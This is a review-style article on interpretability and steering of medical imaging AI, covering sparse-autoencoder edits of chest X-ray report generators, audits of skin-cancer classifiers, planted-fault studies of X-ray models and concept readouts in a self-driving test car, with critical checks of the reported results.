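They first recorded each model's activations while it wrote reports for 3,000 training X-rays, and trained a separate SAE for each of several layers. Each SAE has 32,768 units, with at most 64 active at any token. In each of four layers, they compared activations between the quarter of reports with the most errors and the quarter with the fewest. They shortlisted the roughly 500 units whose average activation differed most between the two groups.

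They then switched off each shortlisted unit on its own while the model wrote reports for 100 validation X-rays. GREEN, a language model trained to compare a generated report with the radiologist's report, counted the clinically significant errors. The unit's effect on one type of error is

Δ = (errors with the unit off − errors with the unit on) / number of reports

Units with a negative Δ were contributing to errors and are candidates for suppression, while those with a positive Δ were preventing errors and are candidates for boosting. The researchers calculated Δ separately for false findings, missed findings, wrong locations and wrong severities.

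A unit can be on both lists. Switching off unit 1925 in layer 16 of RadVLM added 37 missed findings per 100 reports but removed 8 wrong locations. The researchers' rule is to suppress any unit on both lists. Applied literally, it would suppress unit 1925, even though switching that unit off caused more missed findings than switching off any other unit tested in the layer.

Nooralahzadeh and colleagues also describe a method that takes less work, which picks units whose activation correlates with the number of errors. This method can mistake a unit that is active in difficult cases for one that causes errors. Very ill patients have more findings to get wrong, so a unit for fluid around the lungs could correlate with errors even if it helps the model describe the fluid. The researchers preferred measured effects because these show how each unit affects each type of error. They report no comparison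 of reports steered by the two methods, so we do not know how much the extra work improved the reports. The shortlist also depends on a correlation, so a harmful unit that is equally active in good and bad reports would never be tested.

The measured effects may be partly noise, because they all use the same 100 unedited reports as the baseline. If those reports happened to contain unusually few false findings, switching off almost any unit would seem to add some. In RadVLM's layer 24, switching off a unit increased false findings for 494 of the 500 units. In layer 16, it reduced wrong severities for 450 units and increased them for only 14. The researchers interpret these patterns as real differences between layers, but an unusual baseline could also produce them. Switching off randomly chosen units would help distinguish these explanations.

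### Adding only the difference

The researchers also had to keep the SAE's reconstruction error out of the model. Let h be the model's activation vector at one token, z the SAE's unit activations, and z′ the same activations after the edit. The edit sets suppressed units to zero and doubles boosted ones. A simple way to apply it is to blend the edited reconstruction into the original vector:

h′ = (1 − α)h + α · decode(z′)

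Here α is the steering strength. If the reconstruction error is e, then decode(z) = h + e. With no edit at all, z′ equals z and the blend gives h + αe, so the model's activations change even though nobody has changed a unit. The researchers therefore used a residual update, which adds only the difference made by the edit:

h′ = h + α[decode(z′) − decode(z)]

The error is in both reconstructions, so it cancels. With no edit, h′ equals h. When α is 1, this is the same as the method of Stevens and colleagues.

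The reconstruction error is large enough to matter. In RadVLM's layer 20, the average cosine similarity between the original and reconstructed vectors was 0.974. At that similarity, the error is at least 23% as long as the original vector. In an early test, the blend made the reports much worse once α reached 0.25.

*Beyond Interpretability* (Chatzoudis, Li and colleagues, 2025) found a similar problem when using CLIP to classify everyday photographs. Replacing the final activations with their SAE reconstruction reduced accuracy on one dataset from 56.6% to 36.3%. Keeping the original activations and adding only the difference made by the edit raised accuracy to 58.1%.

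The residual update also changes a unit's contribution less than switching the unit off would. The value of α was 0.2 for RadVLM and 0.5 for the other two models. At 0.2, a unit with an activation of 5 contributes as if its activation were 4 when suppressed and 6 when boosted.

### Fewer missed findings, more false ones

The main test used 3,314 X-rays from MIMIC-CXR, which also supplied the training images. The composite score is 40% GREEN, 30% RadGraph (which compares medical terms and the relations between them), 20% CheXbert (which checks for 14 findings) and 10% BERTScore (which compares wording).

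| Model | GREEN score | Composite score | Absolute gain in composite | Relative gain in composite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RadVLM | 27.7 to 28.8 | 31.5 to 33.2 | 1.7 points | 5.4% |
| LLaVA-Rad | 28.5 to 31.4 | 33.3 to 35.7 | 2.4 points | 7.2% |
| CheXOne | 22.3 to 24.9 | 25.0 to 29.2 | 4.2 points | 17.0% |

The 17.0% relative gain for CheXOne does not match its component scores. With the stated weights, its scores before steering give a composite of 26.6, not 25.0, so the gain would be 2.6 points, or about 10%. The same calculation reproduces the relative gains for the other two models.

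GREEN scores improved significantly for all three models, but RadVLM's total errors on MIMIC-CXR went up. The researchers also tested RadVLM with the same SAEs, units and settings on 3,307 X-rays from IU-Xray, a separate public collection.

| RadVLM errors | MIMIC-CXR, before and after | IU-Xray, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| False findings | 5,305 to 6,417 | 2,140 to 2,363 |
| Missed findings | 7,888 to 7,234 | 6,498 to 5,648 |
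| Wrong locations | 1,040 to 1,208 | 203 to 279 |
| Wrong severities | 881 to 953 | 310 to 245 |
| All errors, including comparisons with earlier X-rays | 15,379 to 16,014 | 9,565 to 8,852 |

GREEN can rise while errors increase because of its formula:

GREEN = matched findings / (matched findings + errors)

A report with two matched findings and four errors, one of which is a missed finding, scores 2/6, or 0.33. If steering recovers the missed finding but adds two false ones, the report has three matched findings and five errors, and its score rises to 3/8, or 0.38. On MIMIC-CXR, steering added about 1.7 false findings for every missed finding it removed.

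Nooralahzadeh and colleagues describe this as more complete reporting with some repetition of stock phrases, and note that other measures also improved. In one of their IU-Xray examples, steering recovered a dialysis catheter that the model's original report had left out. In another, it added a mild vertebral compression deformity that was not in the radiologist's report. Whether the trade-off is worthwhile depends on which findings the model recovers and which it adds wrongly, because missing a collapsed lung matters more than including a superfluous remark about the aorta.

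Steering may simply have made the model write more. A longer report gives the model more chances to mention real findings and to invent false ones. Asking the unsteered model for more detailed reports would test this. The researchers also don't report a run that steered the same number of randomly chosen units, so it is unclear how much of the gain depends on the choice of units.

Steering transferred to new images from IU-Xray, but not on every measure. The total number of errors fell, GREEN rose from 49.7 to 53.6, and the composite score rose from 46.5 to 49.0, but CheXbert's score for the 14 findings fell from 49.2 to 47.0.

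No radiologist judged the steered reports in these tests. GREEN was used both to help choose the units and to score the result, so the edit could have raised the score partly through GREEN's own mistakes. Scores on RadGraph also rose, which makes it less likely that those mistakes account for all of the improvement. All the scores also treat the radiologist's written report as complete. If the radiologist left out a harmless old fracture and the model mentions it, the mention counts as a false finding.

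### The names came second

Nooralahzadeh and colleagues chose units without using labels. Afterwards, they wrote short names for 12 of RadVLM's units, based on the three pieces of generated text that activated each one most strongly. They did not test whether the names predict activation on new text, so the steering results are not evidence that the names are right.

The researchers trust the measured effect of editing a unit over its name, which would have been a poor guide. Unit 2541 is most active where the report lists two findings together, such as fluid around a lung and partly collapsed lung tissue. Switching it off reduced missed findings by 9 per 100 reports and added 14 false ones, although an engineer would expect the model to leave out paired findings.

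Unit 15810 is active when the model keeps repeating that the patient has an artificial heart valve. Switching it off in the screening test added 30 false findings per 100 reports, although an engineer going by the text alone would probably suppress it to stop the repetition. The researchers therefore call it a "repetition-loop brake", but that name is uncertain. The unit was clearly active in only 43 of 9,951 reports, so we would expect it in fewer than one of the 100 screening reports. A single report with runaway repetition, or an unusual baseline, could account for the whole effect.

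Measured effects are still a better basis than names for choosing edits, but 100 reports are too few to establish the effect of a rarely active unit. Testing it on reports in which it is active would be more informative.

### Which effects the models share

Unit numbers have no meaning across models. Unit 4240 in RadVLM's SAE has no connection with unit 4240 in LLaVA-Rad's. The researchers therefore compared what the units do. For each model and layer, they took up to 100 of the highest-ranked units for boosting and as many for suppression, and calculated the share that mainly affected each type of error. The overlap between two models is

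overlap = sum of the smaller shares / sum of the larger shares

For example, suppose the shares for the four error types are 50%, 30%, 10% and 10% in one model, and 30%, 50%, 10% and 10% in another. If we compare the two models' shares for each type, the smaller ones add up to 80% and the larger ones to 120%, so the overlap is 80/120, or about 0.67.

| Models compared | Overlap for boosted units | Overlap for suppressed units |
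|---|---|---|
| RadVLM and LLaVA-Rad | 0.65 | 0.42 |
| RadVLM and CheXOne | 0.75 | 0.58 |
| LLaVA-Rad and CheXOne | 0.75 | 0.41 |

Boosted units, which prevented errors, had more similar effects across models than suppressed units, which contributed to errors. The 95% intervals for the two groups overlap for RadVLM and CheXOne, so the difference is less certain for that pair. An engineer cannot reuse one model's list of harmful units on another and has to repeat the screening, which took about 20 GPU-hours for RadVLM.

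The researchers suggest that all three models learned the same good habits of radiology writing, such as checking each part of the chest in turn, but picked up different stock phrases. This fits the names they gave to RadVLM's units, but they named no units in the other two models. They also measured overlap using only four types of error. Two units can both prevent false findings while responding to completely different text, so a high overlap does not mean the models share features. Nobody has tested whether one model's boosted units can help an engineer choose units in another.

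### Steering photographs without labels

VS2, a steering method from Chatzoudis and colleagues, needs no feature labels or screening. It amplifies every SAE unit that is active on an image, whatever the unit responds to. With SAEs trained on unlabelled images from each dataset, VS2 improved CLIP's accuracy on all nine datasets, by up to 4.1 percentage points, but none of the datasets was medical.

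The researchers show that, before a final rescaling, this edit is equivalent to

x′ = x + α(x − b) + αe

Here x is the image's activation vector, b is approximately the average vector over the training images, and e is the reconstruction error. Amplifying all the active units therefore moves an image away from the average and emphasises what is unusual about it. If the SAE reconstructed x perfectly, e would be zero and the same edit would need only the average vector, not the SAE. This makes the improvement weak evidence that individual units are meaningful.

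Choosing among the units can help much more. In another experiment, Chatzoudis and colleagues found similar training images for each test image. They boosted units typical of these neighbours in one class and subtracted those typical of the others. The largest gain was 21.4 points when they used the neighbours' true classes. When they used CLIP's predictions instead, the gain was 15.2 points in the same test and only 1 to 2 points on bird species. They conclude that the units most useful for reconstructing an image are not always the most useful for classifying it.

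An SAE can also reduce accuracy on unfamiliar images. One trained on three of the datasets lowered accuracy on photographs of aircraft from 24.9% to 18.6%. When the program skipped images that the SAE reconstructed badly, it steered almost none of the aircraft photographs, and accuracy returned to 24.9%. A similar check could help when a hospital's X-rays differ from those used to train the SAE.

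### Keeping and deleting units in mammograms

*Mammo-SAE* (Nakka, 2025) trained an SAE on Mammo-CLIP, the breast-image model that Salahuddin and colleagues also labelled. The tests used a public collection of about 20,000 mammograms and separate classifiers for masses and suspicious calcifications. Nakka ranked the SAE's 16,384 units by their average activation on images with each finding and on images without it.

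In several cases, keeping only about ten top units from each ranking nearly restored the classifier's original AUC. Deleting more than ten caused a sharp drop. Nakka presents the results as curves and does not compare them with the effect of deleting other units.

This comparison is especially important because the units are ranked by average activation. The highest-ranked units usually contribute most to the reconstructed activations, so deleting them changes the classifier's input a lot, whatever they respond to. A matched control would delete other units that contribute about as much.

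Some of the top units were active on annotated calcifications. Another, unit 15699, was active on the background in images both with and without calcifications. Nakka interprets this as evidence that the classifier partly relies on an irrelevant cue, but did not switch off that unit alone. A unit that is equally active in both groups may have little effect on which images the classifier flags as suspicious.

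### One unit or a whole prototype in tissue slides

In November 2026, Qin, Liu-Swetz and colleagues tested in *SCALE* whether steering a single SAE unit is enough to change how tissue looks in a realistic way. Pathology models divide a microscope slide into many small tiles, convert each tile into a vector, and combine the vectors into a prediction for the slide. The researchers trained an SAE with 12,288 units on 141 million tiles from 32 groups of cancer patients.

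To push a slide's prediction towards "tumour", for example, their system first finds the unit that is most characteristic of tumour slides compared with normal ones. It then takes the ten tiles that activate this unit most and averages their activations over all 12,288 units. This average is the prototype p, and the system moves a tile's activations z towards it:

z′ = (1 − s)z + sp

The strength s is usually 0.9. The system decodes z′, mixes 10% of the result with 90% of the tile's original vector, and uses an image generator to draw the new tissue. The unchanged classifier then scores the new image.

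Suppose a tile's activations for crowded glands, dark nuclei and mucus are (0, 1, 0), and the prototype's are (5, 4, 3). With s = 0.9, steering towards the prototype gives (4.5, 3.7, 2.7). Steering only the crowded glands unit to the same level gives (4.5, 1, 0), a combination that may never occur in real tissue.

Qin and colleagues found that steering a single unit often produced unrelated changes or visible faults in the image. Six pathologists reviewed 30 cases, two per case, without knowing which method had produced each image. In 55 of 60 assessments, they rated the full method's image as more plausible than both alternatives, one of which steered a single unit. In 58 of 60, they judged the edited image closer to the intended class than the original. These checks are stronger than the automatic scores for the chest X-ray reports because specialists looked at the results.

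The edits also shifted predictions in the intended direction. On slides of normal colon tissue, the average predicted probability of a tumour rose from about 2% to 72% after the system edited about 50 tiles, and to 99% after about 140.

However, the prototype makes it harder to say which feature caused the change. The ten tiles may share dark nuclei, mucus and staining as well as crowded glands, and the edit adds everything they share. A higher tumour probability therefore shows that the classifier responds to the combination, but not that it relies on the feature named in the label. Editing a single unit isolates the feature better, but the classifier may then react to faults in the edited image.

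*Dissecting and directing pathology foundation models*, a June 2026 preprint by Kim, Kaczmarzyk and colleagues, reports better results with single units. As the team gradually increased a "lymphocyte" unit, the generated images showed more and more of these immune cells. Pathologists confirmed that the units they reviewed matched recognisable tissue features. The team used a different pathology model, SAE and image generator, any of which could explain the disagreement. The type of feature may also matter, since adding immune cells rearranges the tissue less than turning normal glands into a tumour. Kim and colleagues also report that switching off units for tissue folds makes a classifier rely less on the folds.

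### Verdicts

Each verdict is about a prediction, which came from the screening test for the three report generators in the 2026 study and from a feature's label or apparent meaning for the other models.

| Edit | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| MAIRA-2, labelled units amplified | Partly | Some reports changed as the labels predicted, but unrelated changes were more common. |
| RadVLM, LLaVA-Rad and CheXOne, units chosen by effect | Partly | Overall scores rose, but RadVLM gained more false findings than it lost missed ones on MIMIC-CXR. |
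| Everyday photographs, all active units amplified | Not tested | Accuracy rose, but the method made no prediction about any named feature. |
| Mammograms, top units kept or deleted | Not tested | Nobody switched off the suspected background unit alone or deleted comparable units as a control. |
| Tissue slides, steered towards a prototype | Partly | Predictions moved towards the intended class, but the edit changed many features besides the named one. |

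## Finding faults in skin-cancer products and radiograph classifiers

Naming a cue can be useful even if nobody edits the model. A clinic that knows its skin-cancer tool responds to pink lighting can change its lamps, and the developer can collect better training images. The name has to lead people to a real fault, preferably one they did not already suspect. Researchers have tested this on two skin-cancer apps that the public could download and on research models for skin photographs and X-rays.

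Most of the names in this section describe changes to an image or differences between groups of images. An engineer can use them to learn what a model responds to, but not to decide which neurons to prune.

### An audit of five skin-cancer systems

In *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*, DeGrave, Cai and colleagues (2023) audited five systems that distinguish melanomas from similar-looking harmless lesions.

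| System | Status at the time of the audit |
|---|---|
| Scanoma | Smartphone app on the market |
| Smart Skin Cancer Detection | Smartphone app on the market |
| ModelDerm 2018 | Academic model. A later version, which the researchers could not obtain, had approval for use in Europe. |
| DeepDerm | Academic copy of a well-known research classifier |
| SIIM-ISIC | Research model, a smaller rebuild of a competition winner |

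The researchers extracted the two apps' networks from their Android files. Their rebuilt version of Scanoma gave nearly the same outputs as the original, with a correlation of 0.99. For Smart Skin Cancer Detection, they replaced the step in which the user draws a box around the lesion, so the audit covers only the app's network.

For each system, they trained image generators to alter a photograph until the prediction crossed the line between benign and malignant. Training minimised

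realism penalty + 3 × reconstruction error + prediction error

The realism penalty is high when the altered image does not look like a real photograph. The reconstruction error is high when the generator cannot turn the altered image back into the original, which discourages unnecessary changes. The prediction error is high when the system's output misses its target. An earlier version of the method gave the reconstruction error a weight of 100. DeGrave and colleagues lowered it to 3 to make the differences visible to people, so the alterations are larger than they need to be to flip the prediction.

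Each photograph was turned into a benign version and a malignant version. Two dermatologists independently compared thousands of these pairs without knowing which system or prediction each image belonged to. They described every difference they noticed in their own words, so they could name cues that nobody had listed beforehand.

| Cue | Medically sound? | Effect on the prediction | Confirmed separately? |
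|---|---|---|---|
| Darker lesion | Yes | Towards melanoma, except for ModelDerm on dermatoscope images | No |
| More colours in the lesion | Yes | Usually towards melanoma | No |
| Irregular pigment network | Yes | Towards melanoma in three systems | No |
| Blue-white veil | Yes | Towards melanoma, mostly in SIIM-ISIC | No |
| Brown spots on surrounding skin | Debatable, as they can indicate sun damage | Varies by system | No |
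| Hair on surrounding skin | Doubtful | Usually towards benign in dermatoscope images | No |
| Darker surrounding skin | Doubtful | Towards melanoma in ordinary photographs | No |
| Pinker image | No | Varies by system | Yes |

A dermatoscope is a magnifying instrument that shows deeper layers of the skin. ModelDerm's training data contained no images taken with one, which may explain why it treated dark lesions in such images as a sign of a harmless mole.

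To test the effect of the pink tint, the researchers changed the colour of 20,260 dermatoscope images by a controlled amount and ran them through all five systems. Making the images pinker shifted DeepDerm's predictions towards benign and Scanoma's towards malignant, as the dermatologists' notes had suggested. The largest average change was a drop of 0.17 in DeepDerm's output, which ranges from 0 to 1. The edit left lightness unchanged, so it avoided one problem with the melanoma pruning experiment, where the pink blend also lightened dark moles.

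DeGrave and colleagues take this result as support for the other cues too. It shows that the method can find a real fault, but it is only one test. The researchers could not test the other cues in the same way because no available tool could, for example, add a pigment network without changing anything else. The generator often changed several things at once, and the realism penalty could favor changing things that usually occur together. If older patients have both darker lesions and more brown spots, a generator that darkens the lesion may add spots to keep the picture plausible, even if the spots don't affect the system's output. The researchers modified the method to discourage such incidental changes, but only a separate test can rule out that a cue is one of them.

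The darker surrounding skin is especially hard to interpret. The systems may predict malignancy more often for people with dark skin, or they may be responding to poor lighting. DeGrave and colleagues say that they cannot tell from their images which explanation is right, and that both are concerning.

The audit also reveals little about cues that rarely appear in the images. The researchers give patches as an example, so the audit could miss a coloured plaster beside a melanoma, one of the main concerns in the pruning experiment.

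Medically sound cues do not guarantee accurate diagnoses either. Scanoma agreed most closely with the dermatologists about which image in a pair looked more malignant, although other systems were better at detecting melanoma. In one case, Scanoma wrongly called a harmless lesion malignant because it was dark and had an irregular pigment network. The dermatologists on the team would have taken a biopsy for the same reasons. None of the five systems performed satisfactorily on a separate set of 282 photographs that included many skin tones and uncommon conditions.

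### MONET: naming what the errors have in common

Having dermatologists inspect thousands of images for an audit is expensive. *MONET helps paint a clearer picture of medical AI systems* (University of Washington's Allen School, 2024) announced MONET, a program that automatically connects skin images to medical terms. MONET is related to CLIP and was trained on 105,550 skin images and their descriptions from medical articles and textbooks. It scores how well a concept such as "ulcer" fits an image.

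Its developers checked the scores against experts' annotations for 21 concepts. The average AUROC was 0.766, compared with 0.692 for ordinary CLIP. The scores are useful for comparing large groups of images, but they are wrong for many individual ones.

To audit a classifier, the developers group its test images by visual similarity. They pick the groups on which the classifier does worse than average, compare each with a similar group on which it does well, and rank the concepts that differ most between the two. Because the method starts from errors, it cannot find a shortcut that gives the right answers on the test images. For example, if rulers accompany melanoma in both the training and test data, relying on rulers causes few errors, and no group does much worse than average.

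The developers validated the method by planting faults in classifiers. In each run, they trained a classifier on 500 malignant images that all showed a concept, such as a crust, and 500 benign images without it. On test images with this link reversed, the average AUROC fell from 0.779 to 0.458. They did 20 runs for each of five concepts and counted a run as a success if the planted concept was among the top names for at least one poorly classified group.

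About 20 groups were below average in each run, so there were many chances to succeed. Suppose each of 20 groups received k names drawn at random from the 48 concepts in the annotated dataset. The probability that the planted concept appears at least once is

1 − (1 − k/48)^20

| Names counted per group | MONET | CLIP | Random names |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59% | 27% | 34% |
| 2 | 80% | 52% | 57% |
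| 3 | 89% | 66% | 72% |

The random figures are only a rough guide, because real groups tend to share names, which would lower the figures. Even so, the 89% is much less impressive than it looks, and the 59% for the first name is better evidence that MONET works. An engineer who did not know the answer would also have to choose from up to 60 names from 20 groups, most of them wrong, and the developers did not test whether anyone could pick the right one.

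They then tried the method on real differences between two hospitals. Redness was more common in benign lesions in the Vienna images and in malignant lesions in the Barcelona images. A classifier trained on the Vienna images had an AUROC of 0.885 on new images from Vienna but only 0.707 on those from Barcelona. Several of the groups with many errors had names related to redness, and in one of them the classifier labeled 55 of 74 malignant lesions as benign. A classifier trained on the Barcelona images made the opposite mistake on images from Vienna. In its worst group, with names such as "pinkish" and "erythema" (reddened skin), it labeled 103 of 197 benign lesions as malignant.

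The errors at both hospitals go in the direction that the redness explanation predicts. But the hospitals may also differ in their cameras, patients and choice of lesions, any of which could be correlated with redness. Changing the colour of the same images, as DeGrave and colleagues did, would show how much of the drop redness causes. The developers don't report doing this, or retraining a classifier with the link between redness and diagnosis removed.

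### Planted faults in X-ray models

In both skin studies, the researchers were looking for any fault they could find. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) asked whether an engineer with no particular suspicion would notice the fault in a faulty model.

They trained research models to estimate a child's stage of development from 12,282 hand X-rays and to grade arthritis from 5,778 knee X-rays. A third set of models recognised dog breeds. To plant a fault, they added one of three cues to all training images of one class: a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background. For example, every hand X-ray of a child before puberty might carry the tag "MGH". They measured the fault as

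score = P(model predicts "before puberty" once the tag is added, given that it predicted another class without it)

Models with a score above 0.85 counted as faulty. Models that scored below 0.1 for every cue and every class counted as sound.

Among other tools, the researchers tested the concept-direction method of Kim and colleagues, which measures how sensitive a model's prediction of a class is to a concept the user supplies. A radiologist marked the parts of the hand that doctors use to judge bone age, such as the wrist and the finger joints. The researchers fitted a direction for each of these parts, as well as directions for the planted cues.

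Concept scores for the right cue revealed the tag and the stripes but not the blur. Scores for the parts of the hand alone did not differ significantly between faulty and sound models. An engineer who had never thought of hospital tags would therefore see a list of sensible anatomical concepts and no sign of a problem. The scores for the hand parts may still have differed, but by too little for this test to detect.

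The researchers also tried a program that cuts images into segments and treats each one as a candidate concept, so that nobody has to think of the cue first. It isolated the tag in only 25% of examples and did not work for the stripes or the blur.

Heatmaps, which highlight the pixels that most affect a prediction, could highlight a tag on a hand X-ray even for sound models, which ignore the tag. The similarity between the heatmap and the tag's true area, where 1 is a perfect match, was 0.65 to 0.81 for faulty models and 0.46 to 0.61 for sound ones. Someone who saw a highlighted tag could easily blame a sound model. The concept scores produced no such false alarms.

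### What 200 people concluded

Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people to judge the dog-breed models. About half had trained a machine-learning model, and 52 had no familiarity with the field. Each participant saw either one kind of explanation or only the model's predictions, then rated whether they would recommend the model for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The researchers warned only one of two groups that the model might rely on a misleading cue. The table gives median ratings.

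| Explanation | Not warned, sound model | Not warned, faulty model | Warned, sound model | Warned, faulty model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Heatmaps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Only participants who had been warned and saw concept scores rejected the faulty model, giving it a median rating of 2. Participants who had not been warned did not clearly reject it, whichever type of explanation they saw. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the explanation tools are ineffective for finding faults the user does not already suspect.

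Concept scores made people more cautious about the faulty model, even without a warning. Unwarned people who saw the scores rated it one point below the sound model, the same gap as with a warning. They also rated it one point lower than people who saw only predictions did, a difference the researchers report as statistically significant. But their median rating of 3 is neutral and would not stop a hospital from installing the model. The ratings also do not show whether anyone had found the actual fault or merely felt uneasy.

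The study used pictures of dogs, so it is indirect evidence about radiologists. They may notice an odd hospital tag more readily than a layperson notices an odd mark on a dog photograph. But they see such tags every day and may have learned to ignore them.

### A reply: information that people cannot see

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that explanations can contain evidence of a fault even when people miss it. They added one of three cues (a small square, a stripe or random noise) to simple pictures of geometric shapes. For each cue, they trained 100 faulty models and 100 sound ones. A program learned from the explanations of 70 models of each kind and then had to identify the faulty ones among the remaining 60, where random guessing would be 50% accurate.

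| Explanation | Accuracy on flat shapes | Accuracy on 3D scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Heatmaps | 72% to 83% | 99% to 100% |
| Influential training images | 80% to 89% | 68% to 87% |
| Extracted concepts | 71% to 74% | 57% to 72% |

In the 3D scenes, the program could identify a faulty model from heatmaps of images that lacked the cue and belonged to an unrelated class. People would see nothing unusual in the same heatmaps. Concepts did worst in five of the six comparisons, partly because a short list of concept values carries less information than a heatmap with a value for every pixel. They were most useful when the cue was present in the image.

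This does not contradict the results with people, because Cardozo and colleagues tested no human users. Their program also had a large advantage over an engineer. It had learned from 70 models with exactly the fault it was meant to detect, so the fault was not really unknown. An engineer with a single X-ray model has no such collection and would have to guess the fault before building one. Cardozo and colleagues also used a different concept tool from the one Adebayo and colleagues tested, so their reply is not a replication. A search for later work found no repeat of the user study with radiographs and radiologists.

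### Medical products in use

A search for public records up to December 2026 found no case in which a regulator, manufacturer or hospital changed a medical model in use because of a feature label. Manufacturers rarely publish why they retrain a model, so such a change could have happened without appearing in public records.

The closest example is a fault that researchers found by a simpler method, without labeling anything inside the network. DeGrave (2024), in the doctoral thesis *Auditing the Reasoning Processes of Medical-Image AI*, describes a skin-cancer system with European approval that relied partly on the violet ink surgeons use to mark skin. Investigators had to suspect the ink first, and then compared the system's outputs before and after they put it on patients' skin. By comparing accuracy in different groups of patients, researchers also found that X-ray models for collapsed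 lungs relied on chest drains.

DeGrave had not seen concept bottleneck models in clinical use. According to the thesis, the team avoided concept directions in its audit because it doubted their validity. One doubt was whether a single direction represents a concept well, a problem that also affected attempts to remove artefacts.

The online version of FotoFinder's *Moleanalyzer pro*, which assesses skin lesions, can show doctors a heatmap beside its score. The manufacturer suggests using the heatmap to check whether artefacts may have influenced the result. A doctor who sees a highlighted ruler can take another photograph or give the score less weight, but the model stays the same for the next patient. Adebayo and colleagues did not test this product, but the false alarms they found are a reason for caution.

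Changes to a product's model are more likely to come from new data. DERM, a tool that can help hospitals prioritise suspected skin cancers, does not update itself. Changing its algorithm requires retraining with additional images, according to *Digital technologies for the detection of melanoma*, a briefing from NICE, the body that advises the health service in England. A named cue could help developers decide which images to add, but the briefing mentions no such case. MONET could supply the names, but *Synthesized clinical notes enable training robust multimodal AI models from unimodal dermatology* (2026) describes it as used mainly in research.

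### Verdicts

Concept scores can help confirm a fault that people already suspect if the cue is visible and someone tests it against the right class. They failed for the blurred background even when the researchers knew what to look for.

The pink tint is the best result for finding a fault that nobody suspects. The dermatologists noticed it without a list, and the researchers confirmed it by changing only the colour. Nobody planted faults in those five systems, so the share of real faults that the audit missed is unknown.

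| Evidence | Suspected fault | Unsuspected fault |
|---|---|---|
| Five skin-cancer systems | Not tested | Partly: a separate test confirmed the pink tint but none of the other cues. |
| MONET, planted concepts | Not tested | Partly: the right name came first for at least one group in 59% of runs, but among many wrong ones. |
| MONET, two hospitals | Not tested: nobody changed the redness of the images. | Not tested |
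| X-ray models, concept scores | As predicted for the tag and stripes, no effect for the blur | No effect |
| Dog-breed models, people with concept scores | As predicted: they rejected the faulty model. | Partly: they became more cautious but did not reject it. |

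## Concept readouts on a self-driving test car

In *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars* (2024), Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues showed named concepts to a driver while a real car was driving itself, whereas researchers audited the skin and X-ray classifiers using stored images. Their system, CW-Net (concept-wrapper network), comes from MIT and Motional, a self-driving car company.

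The test car ran an experimental planner, the software that decides where a car goes and how fast. All the tests took place on a closed course or a private lot. An experienced safety driver could take over, an engineer ran the software, and a researcher directed the tests.

### How CW-Net chooses a trajectory

A self-driving car's perception software turns sensor data into a list of detected objects. The planner combines this list with a map and a route, then chooses a trajectory. CW-Net is part of the planner, so it receives detected objects rather than camera images.

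The original planner generates several candidate trajectories for each scene. It encodes the scene together with candidate i as a list of numbers zᵢ, and its last layer, the reward layer R, turns this list into a single number:

rᵢ = R(zᵢ)

The planner picks the candidate with the highest reward. It learned to assign rewards from 80 hours of expert human driving, so a high reward means the candidate resembles what a human driver would do.

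CW-Net replaces the reward layer with two new layers:

cᵢ = C(zᵢ)

r′ᵢ = R′(cᵢ)

The concept classifier C computes a score for each named concept, such as "approaching stopped vehicle", "close to another vehicle" or "close to cyclist". The new reward layer R′ receives only these scores.

The researchers trained the two new layers together and froze the rest of the planner. C learned to recognise the type of scene from labelled examples, and R′ learned to prefer the trajectory the original planner had chosen. The result is a concept bottleneck model like the one for knee X-rays, but built on a planner that could already drive.

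The new layers hardly changed the driving. In simulations on nuPlan, a large driving benchmark, every measure of performance stayed within 1% of the original planner's. The new version also matched the original planner in 94% to 95% of cases.

In the car, a dashboard showed the concept scores for the chosen trajectory as percentages, along with a map of the detected objects and the planned trajectory.

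### How often the concept scores were right

Kenny and colleagues tested the concept classifier on held-out driving data. Averaged over the concepts, accuracy was 54%, precision was 23%, recall was 77%, and the F1 score was 0.31. The classifier found most of the scenes that contained a concept, but about three in four of its detections were false alarms.

A single concept with exactly these average values for accuracy, precision and recall would have to be present in about 164 of every 1,000 scenes. The classifier would detect it in 126 of those scenes, but would also report it in about 422 scenes without it. It would be correct in about 540 of the 1,000 scenes, while a display that never reported the concept would be correct in about 836.

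The three concepts that mattered in the road tests had below-average precision: 20% for "approaching stopped vehicle", 10% for "close to another vehicle" and 0% for "close to cyclist". A precision of 0% means the classifier never, or almost never, detected a cyclist correctly.

Incomplete labels may understate the classifier's accuracy. If a scene's only label is "approaching stopped vehicle", a detection of "close to another vehicle" may count as a false alarm even when there are cars on both sides. Still, these scores are not a reliable description of the road, so their value depends on whether they describe what the planner is responding to.

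### Stuck beside parked cars

The test car repeatedly stopped shortly before a pedestrian pick-up and drop-off zone. The safety driver thought it was stopping because of the zone, but the display showed a high score for "close to another vehicle", and vehicles were parked nearby.

To test this explanation, the driver took control and moved the car farther from the parked vehicles. The score fell, and the car started moving when the driver switched self-driving back on. The researchers also compared the score with the car's speed across all their tests. A threshold from this comparison matched when the car stopped and started in this situation.

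The driver's test is better evidence than the display, because the display could not have shown the pick-up zone as a concept. The researchers used different lists of concepts for different datasets, and no list contained both "close to another vehicle" and the pick-up zone. Even if the zone had been the cause, the display would have shown some other concept.

Even the driver's test leaves some doubt, because moving a car changes its position relative to everything around it. Leaving the car in place and driving the parked vehicles away would have been a cleaner test. Since the planner reads a list of objects, an engineer could also delete the parked vehicles from the list, replay the recorded scene, and see whether the planner still chose to stop.

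This situation also used a different version of CW-Net, in which the concept classifier runs in parallel with the planner's own scoring of trajectories. The classifier's scores can accurately indicate what the planner is doing even if the planner's decision does not depend on them, so this design does not guarantee that "close to another vehicle" caused the stop.

### Braking for a vehicle that was not there

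At another location, the car reliably stopped next to a traffic cone. The driver blamed the cone, but the score for "approaching stopped vehicle" peaked shortly before the car stopped, even though there was no vehicle ahead.

The researchers removed the cone and repeated the test. The car stopped at the same place, and the concept score rose and fell in nearly the same way. They aligned the two recordings in time and measured the distance between the curves, where zero means identical. The distance was 1.12 for the concept score and 1.6 for the speed, compared with an average of over 200 for randomly chosen events.

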